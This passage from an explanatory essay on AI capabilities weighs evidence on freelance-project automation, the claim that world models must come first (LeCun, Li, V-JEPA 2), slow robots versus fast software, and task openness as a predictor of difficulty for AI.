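It is unclear whether vague instructions explain the index's low starting score. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts the index with a set of OpenAI tasks on which human raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to the professional's 47% of the time. Those tasks came with detailed specifications, while Windfall calls the index's briefs underspecified. But Mazeika and colleagues say their briefs contained enough information to do the job. Their projects were also longer and involved much more sound, video and design, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of project length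 and type of work.

The index excludes some of the most open-ended work, including projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. Lee expects these parts of office work to remain difficult for AI the longest, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% hardly tests his forecast.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

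### Do world models have to come first?

Some prominent researchers still think AI has to understand physical space before it can go much further. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, set out one version of this view in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because the teenager already has a world model. His proposed machine would predict the results of possible actions, score each result and choose the best sequence of actions. It would predict only the features that matter. For example, a self-driving car would need to predict that an oncoming van will turn, but not how the leaves beside the road will move.

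LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, that comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years. LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough.

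Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the labelled photo dataset behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, calls the missing ability spatial intelligence. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she described it as the scaffolding of human thought, citing Watson and Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by building physical models. She also wrote that leading AI models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size.

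Li's description fits the models of 2025, which contradicted themselves about half the time in the *MetaSpace* tests. It fits less well now that general-purpose models find objects in simulated homes almost as reliably as people. The byte count is weaker evidence than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is far less repetitive. People blind from birth also receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they reason well.

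Another reply is that world models are necessary but don't have to be built separately. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must already have learned a world model. Their theorem doesn't establish which data will produce one, however, so LeCun could be right that video is a much better source than text, at least for robots. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), LeCun and colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could use a robot to move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

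That is good evidence about robots. The claim that world models must come first for AI in general needs further evidence, such as a model that gets better at drafting contracts or proving theorems after being trained on video. In mathematics, at least, AI has already become capable without world models coming first.

### Slow robots and fast software

Someone can reject the general bottleneck and still expect slow robots to hold back the economy. Suppose a house takes ten months to build, with two months of drawings, permits and orders and eight months on site. If AI did all the office work instantly, the house would still take eight months. Robots that doubled the speed of the site work would save four months. The greater the physical share of a job, the less software alone can speed it up, however good it is. This limits AI's usefulness in construction but not in mathematics.

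Ability doesn't turn directly into economic value in office work either. The 2.5% of freelance projects that Manus completed were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). In *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace*, Rinehart (2026) judged in July that AI was affecting narrow categories of work and had not yet transformed the wider economy. Lee adds that even programming hasn't seen the mass unemployment many people expected.

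Narayanan thinks such delays are normal. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power, partly because the supporting infrastructure wasn't there. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, weak economic figures, like the rarity of household robots, are poor evidence that AI lacks an ability.

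### Openness as a predictor

A narrower claim still holds, namely that a task's openness predicts its difficulty for AI better than whether the task is physical. A task is open to the extent that nobody can list what might happen or quickly check the result.

| | Mostly closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **On a computer** | Riemann hypothesis: proved | Freelance projects: 41.3% |
| **In the physical world** | Drone race on a known course: beat human champions | Robot in short household tasks: 52% |

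The table's columns differ more than its rows do. But anyone can fill a table like this with convenient examples, which is Narayanan's own complaint about Moravec's paradox, so it should also include an example that doesn't fit the pattern easily.

Putting a peg into a hole is about as closed as a physical task can be, because the parts are known, the goal never changes and anyone can see whether the peg went in. Yet *The Curse of Precision* found that a tighter fit made extra training data far less useful. The cause is the precision required, not openness. That difficulty is specifically physical and has no equivalent in writing a contract, so the result doesn't support the idea of a general bottleneck.

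Logos complicate the argument in the other direction. No formula defines a good logo, but even in 2025 some AI-made logos were as good as the professional's. Models had been trained on an enormous number of logos, and a client can judge one at a glance. How well AI does a particular job may therefore depend on how much recorded work of that kind exists, as well as on how open the job is.
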